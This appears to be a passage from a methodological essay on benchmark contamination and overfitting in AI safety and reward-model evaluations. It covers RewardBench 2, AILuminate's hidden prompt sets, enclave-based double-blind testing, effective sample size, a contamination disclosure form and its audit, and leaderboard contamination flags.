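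RewardBench 2 scores were a poorer guide when the reward models were used to train a chat model by reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored between 50 and 69 produced about equally good chat models, which averaged 59.5 to 60.7 on nine tests. Two that scored 72 and 73 produced chat models that averaged 55.8 and 54.5, hardly better than the 54.1 before training. Those two had started from a different base model than the chat model.

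Scores have risen since the benchmark came out. The best model in Malik and colleagues' June 2025 comparison, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 77.2. A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) lists 84.1 for the Skywork model used as the flagship's closest sibling in the JudgeBench test, and 82.3 for a system that grades with written criteria. An older model, INF-ORM, scored 76.5 in both comparisons, so the rise comes from newer systems.

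Some of this progress may be real, and some may come from fitting the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, refined its method on 500 RewardBench 2 items and tested it on the other 1,263 that suited the method. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it makes RewardBench 2 a same-source test for it. Malik and colleagues had collected new prompts for the benchmark one year earlier to avoid relying on older tests.

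### Hidden prompts in AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers. Three suppliers wrote its prompts in roughly equal numbers and had to record whether a language model had helped. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test needed. MLCommons randomly drew a practice set and an official set from this pool, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard category. Developers can obtain the practice set, but the official set, which determines the published grade, stays secret. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

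MLCommons' *Technical Users* tells developers that they can use the practice set during alignment and that it should give broadly the same results as the official test, as one would expect from a random split. The two sets have the same suppliers, templates and taxonomy, so the official test is a same-source test for a developer who tunes a model on the practice prompts. It can reveal that the model memorised practice prompts, but not that it learned the suppliers' habits.

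MLCommons does not seem to have published the difference between practice and official scores for any model. With 12,000 prompts in each set, a gap of more than about 0.35 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance for a model that gives unsafe responses to 2 per cent of prompts, provided that the prompts are independent. MLCommons should also clarify which set the 1,200 public prompts come from. Ghosh and colleagues describe them as part of the practice set, but the web page describes them as a sample of the official test. If the web page is right, a tenth of the prompts meant to be hidden are public.

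Two benchmarks outside alignment have compared results on public and private items. *GIM* (2026), which tests tasks that combine several mental skills, did so for 47 model configurations. The two sets of ability estimates correlate at about 0.97, and no model stands out as better on the public items. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests the safety of medical advice, the researchers built two systems to exploit the 30 per cent of cases they had released. One received the released cases and expert answers in its prompt, and the other memorised them through fine-tuning. Both were nearly perfect on the released cases and clearly worse on the private ones. The comparison can therefore detect memorisation, but if the same people wrote the public and private items, it can't detect what a model has learned about those people.

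MLCommons could make its hidden test more independent, without buying more prompts, by dividing its existing prompts by supplier. Two suppliers' prompts would form the practice set, and the third's the official set. Testing models that had trained on none of the prompts would show whether the third supplier's were harder. Both sets would still share a taxonomy.

Hidden prompts also have to stay hidden during the test. When an evaluator tests a proprietary model over the internet, the developer's servers receive every prompt. *AgentHarm* (2024), a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, avoided this by running its private set only on its own Microsoft Azure deployment of the models, which does not pass inputs to the models' developers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced another solution, in which Google ran its Gemini 2.5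 Flash Lite model on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, without seeing the prompts.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The test runs in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory and issue a signed fingerprint of the software they are running. Google and the evaluator each check the fingerprint before Google sends its model and the evaluator sends its prompts. Both must approve the code, and only the agreed results leave the enclave. In the pilot, the evaluator could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services verified the fingerprint, so the test still required some trust in Google. The paper reports no safety scores.

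### Regenerating the items

Test builders can publish the program that generates a test instead of hiding the test, and evaluators can use it to create new items for each round. Angulo and colleagues recommend this partly because it lets anyone reproduce the test. New items remove the advantage of having seen the old ones, but a model trained on the program's output still benefits from that training.

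Let *a* be the score a model would get without help from the generator, *π* the gain from training on the generator's output, and *μ* the extra gain from having seen the test items themselves. If all the items are equally difficult, then

*old items: a + π + μ*

*regenerated items: a + π*

*items from a held-out generator: a*.

Comparing old items with regenerated ones measures only *μ*. In Spiesberger and colleagues' murder-mystery experiment, it would have shown a gap of only 0.6 points between seen and unseen stories, although training had raised the score on the unseen ones by 21 points.

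The evaluator therefore has to hold out the generator as well as the items. Developers can use any public generator, so the held-out one has to stay private, at least until the test is over. One compromise is to publish the method in advance but withhold the parts that shape the prompts, such as the seed scenarios, the instructions and the choice of model. Releasing those parts with the results lets others check the work, and the evaluator can write new ones for the next round.

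### What a thousand items are worth

Generators make it easy to produce thousands of items from a few scenarios, but items from one scenario, like the near-copies in AdvBench, tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. For *n* items divided equally among seeds, with *m* items per seed and a correlation of *ρ* between results from the same seed,

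*n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*.

With 1,000 items from 10 seeds and a correlation of 0.2, each seed has 100 items and

*n_eff = 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 1,000 / 20.8 ≈ 48*.

The test is about as informative as 48 independent items. If the model refuses 90 per cent of the requests, the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points either way. Ignoring the correlation would give a margin of only 1.9 points. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.2 and varies the number of seeds and items.

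| Seeds | Items per seed | Total items | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Writing ten times as many items from the same 10 seeds barely increases the effective size, which cannot exceed the number of seeds divided by the correlation (10 / 0.2 = 50). Doubling the number of seeds nearly doubles the effective size. The same limit applies to the 52,000 prompts on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only twice. If they came from three core scenarios with this correlation, they would provide about as much evidence about new scenarios as 15 independent prompts.

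The calculation also applies to whole sources when the claim concerns requests from any source. If items from the same generator have a correlation of even 0.02, their effective sample size cannot exceed 50, however many seeds the generator uses. Five generators with 200 items each would give an effective sample size of about 200. An evaluator who can afford more prompts should therefore add new writers, generators and scenarios before adding items from existing ones.

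The pilot can be used to estimate the correlation, but only roughly if there are few seeds. Evaluators should also publish the number of seeds. Ghosh and colleagues' checklist of benchmark failures includes inflating a test with small variations of the same prompts, and it lists counting the original prompts and templates as one remedy.

### Too close to the old test, or too far from it

No two sources are fully independent. Human writers have read about the same famous jailbreaks, and language models have been trained on much of the same web text and often on each other's output. As a result, the new test tends to underestimate inflation. Suppose the shared origin adds 20 points to the gain on the old test and 8 points to the gain on the new one. Subtracting the new gain from the old one gives an inflation of 12 points, when the true figure is 20. A large difference is still evidence of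 a problem, but a difference near zero rules out inflation only from the origins that the evaluator changed.

A test from a new source may measure a different property from the original benchmark. Under AILuminate's rules on health advice, for example, a response passes if it contains a suitable disclaimer, and graders must not consider whether the advice is accurate. *First, do NOHARM* compares advice with experts' recommendations. A model that learned to add disclaimers could therefore improve on AILuminate but not on the medical test. That difference would come more from the tests' different definitions of "safe" than from any shared origin between AILuminate and the model's training data.

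An evaluator can check for this problem in two ways before scoring the trained model. One is to mix items from both tests and ask people who don't know each item's source whether it falls under the claim. The other is to compare how the pilot models rank on the old and new tests. If the rankings agree, the tests probably measure much the same thing. If they disagree, a later drop in the trained model's score will be hard to interpret.

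These two objections are hard to answer together, because the changes that make a test more independent also make it more likely to measure something else. An evaluator who can build two new tests should build one that keeps the old taxonomy and topics but changes the writers and the generator, and another that also changes the taxonomy and format. A gain on both tests strongly supports a broad claim of improvement. If the gain appears only on the first test, the developer can still claim that the model has improved on the kind of requests that test contains.

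## Reporting the result and judging someone else's

Most people who read a safety score can't retrain the model or build a new test, so they depend on what the developer publishes with the score, which is often very little. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined the flagship models of 30 developers, all of whom had published results on public benchmarks. Only nine developers gave readers enough information to judge whether test items were in the training data. Four had released the data, and five had published overlap statistics and described their method.

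The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers models from before September 2024. Its standard was low, since it did not grade the quality of any developer's search for overlap, and a developer could pass without mentioning shared generators or annotators. Zhang and colleagues compare overlap statistics to confidence intervals, which statisticians must publish with their estimates but can choose how to calculate.

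### What to publish with a safety score

A reader needs the following to weigh a score:

- the claim that the score is supposed to support, and every origin that the test shares with any stage of training
- each search for overlap, with the data it covered, the matching rule, the number of matches and the known errors
- scores before and after training on a same-source test and an independent-source test, with intervals and the number of separate scenarios behind the prompts
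- the share of harmless requests that the model refuses
- the judge's relation to the models that wrote the training data, and its errors on a sample that people graded
- whatever nobody checked, or nobody outside the company could check.

This information belongs next to the score. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of its blackmail test, but the disclosure was 17 pages away from the score.

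Developers should also sort their search matches by kind, because a single percentage mixes leaked questions with news quotations and stock phrases. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a phrase that opens many questions in the LSAT, an American law-school entrance exam. A match on that phrase suggests that the training data contain LSAT questions or similar ones, which matters for shared provenance, but the match is not itself a leaked question.

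### The four-field form

The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues based on their five types of leak has four fields:

1. **Strata.** The evaluator gives separate scores for named parts of the test, such as categories of harm, each with its size and interval.
2. **Elicitation budget.** This covers the software that ran the model, its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them. For a refusal test, it shows how hard anyone tried to get past the refusals.
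3. **Contamination controls.** Each type (direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired) gets a status of "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
4. **Regeneration.** The evaluator states whether the procedure that produced the items is public, so that others can make new ones.

"Unknown" is a valid entry because no outsider can inspect a closed model's pretraining data. If the form required a yes or no, evaluators who guessed would look better than those who admitted they couldn't tell. Evaluators who enter "unknown" should give one of three reasons: no outsider could verify the answer, nobody checked, or someone knows but is keeping it confidential.

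The reason matters most for the distributional and acquired types. An evaluator can check for these by altering test items or reading a run's transcripts, without seeing any training data, so "unknown" usually means that nobody checked. For the other types, often only the developer knows the answer. The developer is also often the only one who knows whether the training data came from the test's generator, a question about shared provenance that altered items can't settle.

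The form has no field for the judge, and Angulo and colleagues say that grading needs a separate record. They also acknowledge that the form can't expose a false statement and that it has five places where someone can write "controlled" without evidence. They supply a program that flags weak entries, and it flags one of their own worked examples. That example lists acquired leaks as "controlled" because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts, but nobody had monitored the isolation from outside. Under their rules, the entry should be "unknown".

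### A disclosure for an invented model

Suppose a developer trains a chat model called Larch to refuse harmful requests, using prompts from a generator called G. The scores come from the earlier worked example, with 200 prompts in each test. The disclosure below includes the four fields and the details the form leaves out. The 95 per cent intervals in brackets are calculated on the assumption that the prompts are independent.

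| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Larch refuses more harmful requests from ordinary users than it did before training |
| Shared origins | G wrote the training prompts and the same-source test from the same 200 scenarios. Writers with no part in the training data wrote the independent test. Both tests use the training data's list of harms. |
| Same-source refusals | 60% (53–67) before, 95% (91–97) after; gain of 35 points (28–42) |
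| Independent-source refusals | 40% (33–47) before, 55% (48–62) after; gain of 15 points (5–25) |
| Provenance inflation | 20 points (8–32) |
| Strata | Total only. Each category has about 25 prompts, too few for a useful score, so the gain may come from a few categories. |
| Elicitation budget | One attempt per prompt, no jailbreaks, fixed version of public test software |
| Direct | Unknown (nobody outside can verify). Searches by wording and meaning found no duplicates in the alignment data, but the base model's pretraining data are not public. |
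| Derivative | Not controlled. The same-source test and the training prompts come from the same scenarios. |
| Temporal | Not applicable. No item depends on a later event. |
| Distributional | Not controlled on the same-source test. Unknown (not checked) on the independent test, because nobody tried altered items. |
| Acquired | Not applicable. Larch had no tools or network access. |
| Regeneration | The prompts are public, but G's instructions are not |
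| Judge | A model from another company. Whether it trained on G's output is unknown (confidential). People regraded 100 responses from each test and disagreed with the judge on four and five of them. |
| Harmless requests refused | Unknown (not checked) |

The disclosure supports the modest claim that Larch refuses more harmful requests from people who had no part in its training data, by 5 to 25 points. The 95 per cent figure applies only to prompts like G's. The 20-point figure excludes any gain from learning the list of harms, because the two tests share that list.

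The last row is the most serious gap. Larch might refuse more requests of every kind, in which case the 15 points would not show that it had become better at recognising harm. Running a few hundred harmless requests before and after training would settle this with little effort.

### An audit of 41 documents

Angulo and colleagues audited 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party reports to find out how much evaluators already disclose and whether outsiders can apply the five types. Two people who had not helped design the form read each document independently. For the first capability score in the main text, they recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or omitted each of eight items. An author who had done none of the coding settled the disagreements. Three documents dropped out, leaving 38 for the disclosure rates.

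The agreement column gives kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) for the 29 documents that the coders had not used for practice.

| Item | Fully reported | Mentioned at all | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 39% | 58% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 0.10 |
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 0.00 |
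| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 0.24 |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% | 0.35 |

No document covered all five types of leak. This holds despite the coders' low agreement, because neither coder found a document that fully reported the derivative type. Other rates are much less certain. Depending on how the disputes were settled, the rate for strata could be from 14 to 51 per cent, and the rate for acquired leaks from 0 to 45 per cent.

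Some of the low kappas are less serious than they look. The coders agreed on 79 per cent of documents for the derivative type, but nearly every answer was "absent". Kappa discounts that agreement because two people could match it by writing "absent" every time without reading the documents. The low kappas for the strata and acquired items are a real problem, because agreement was also poor on a second measure that allows for rare answers. Of the 18 remaining disagreements about acquired leaks, ten were about whether the item applied to the test. When one coder recoded five documents, the kappa between that coder's old and new answers was 0.84.

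The people who ran a test should therefore fill in the form themselves, since they know which software they used and an outsider has to infer it. They may still struggle to decide whether a model could have acquired answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues wrote firmer rules for that after seeing the disagreements, but nobody has tested those rules. Anyone who fills in the form for someone else's paper should have a second person do it separately and publish both versions. Ranking developers by how many boxes one reader thinks they have ticked would be a mistake.

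The audit looked only at capability scores, so it can't show how often safety scores come with adequate disclosure. Its rule of checking the first score also suits system cards badly, because they cover dozens of evaluations and the first may not be the best documented. None of the 12 cards fully reported any of the eight items for its first score.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Readers often have less evidence than the Larch disclosure provides. A paper may include only a sentence about contamination, like the statement for HARC, which covered exact prompts but not shared origins. The next table lists kinds of evidence from weaker to stronger, with the most a reader can claim from each.

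| Evidence | Permitted claim | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| No identical prompts found | The data searched contain no exact copies of the test prompts | Rewordings, shared origins and data nobody searched |
| No duplicates found by wording or meaning, with error rates published | The data searched contain few or no duplicates | New items from the same source |
| High score on a same-source test, with an interval | The model does well on prompts from that source | Every other source |
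| Score unchanged after removal of a stock phrase or template | The score does not depend on that phrase or template | Other features of the source |
| Good score after retraining without the whole source | The method can do well on that source without its data | Origins that the source shares with the remaining data |
| Gain on one independent-source test | The improvement carries over to at least one other source | Whether that source is typical, and any origin or judge the two tests share |
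| Gain reproduced on several independent sources, with unrelated judges and no rise in harmless refusals | The model has improved on the kinds of request tested | Kinds of request and attack that no test included |

A developer doesn't need every row. If a gain also appears on tests from several independent sources, a few copied prompts in the original benchmark hardly affect the broad claim, although the original score may still be too high. A reader short of time should look for an independent test before studying the overlap search.

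People can claim more than a benchmark result supports. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems were free of contamination. Zhang and colleagues relate that someone later found the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems tried but none of the recent ones. In the paper on Skywork's second series of reward models, Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other benchmarks did not consistently improve. Overfitting is one possible reason, but the newer benchmarks also test different and harder things.

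Counting benchmarks or models does not replace checking their origins. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. If all 16 improve on a benchmark, that is much weaker evidence than if 16 unrelated models improved.

### Leaderboard flags and the reward for secrecy

Publishing training data lets other people find problems in it. After Lambert found RewardBench prompts in Skywork's first dataset, the benchmark's maintainers put a contamination flag beside the models they knew had trained on it. They could do this only because Skywork had released the data and other developers had said they used it.

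Some models could be flagged only because of such statements, as one exchange shows. In *add more contaminated models to the list*, arielgera proposed flagging more models. A maintainer had just added new models whose developer said they were not contaminated, and questioned whether one small reward model and a similar one should be flagged. arielgera replied that those two models' pages listed the Skywork data, and the maintainers accepted the change.

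In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang argues that this arrangement rewards the wrong developers. Developers who release everything have little to gain from gaming a benchmark, because others can catch them, while those who release only the weights can game it for a higher score with less risk of being caught. Wang compares the result to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and won't pay extra for quality, so the sellers of good cars leave. Developers of fully open reward models might likewise give up. Wang objects to the contamination flag because it gives developers another reason to hide their data.

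Skywork's history fits this argument, but only loosely. The company released the data for its first series and was flagged, then kept the data for its second series private. Wang's JudgeBench test later raised doubts about the second series that outsiders couldn't resolve. But there is no evidence that the flag caused the change, and it did Skywork little harm, since the models retrained on cleaned data scored higher. The team also showed some restraint. In the paper on the first series, Liu and colleagues report that further filtering raised their two models' RewardBench scores to 96.8 and 95.5, but that they held those versions back for more testing, partly because they couldn't tell whether the scores reflected overfitting.

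Wang's immediate remedy is to label every model on a leaderboard as open-source, open-weight or closed. This would not penalize disclosure, but a closed model with clean data would get the same label as one trained on the test. Wang also suggests benchmarks with private items, which prevent copying but not shared origins. A third suggestion is a standard test in which each reward model is used to train the same chat model, which would be expensive.

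If a leaderboard uses a single flag for overlap, a model whose data is unavailable looks the same as a clean one. The leaderboard could instead give every model one of three marks: "overlap found", "searched, none found" or "data not available". This would remove the advantage of having data nobody can inspect, provided that readers did not treat "data not available" as a pass. A flag shows only that overlap exists, not how much it raised the score, so the developer of a flagged model should also be able to publish the score of a version retrained without the overlapping data.

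Voluntary standards have had limited success. Zhang and colleagues proposed a common protocol in which developers would measure overlap with the same tools on the same benchmarks. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but it was not widely adopted because developers had too little incentive to be transparent. Direct requests worked better. The researchers contacted every developer that had failed their survey and offered to publicise any new information, and three of the nine that eventually passed did so after this contact.
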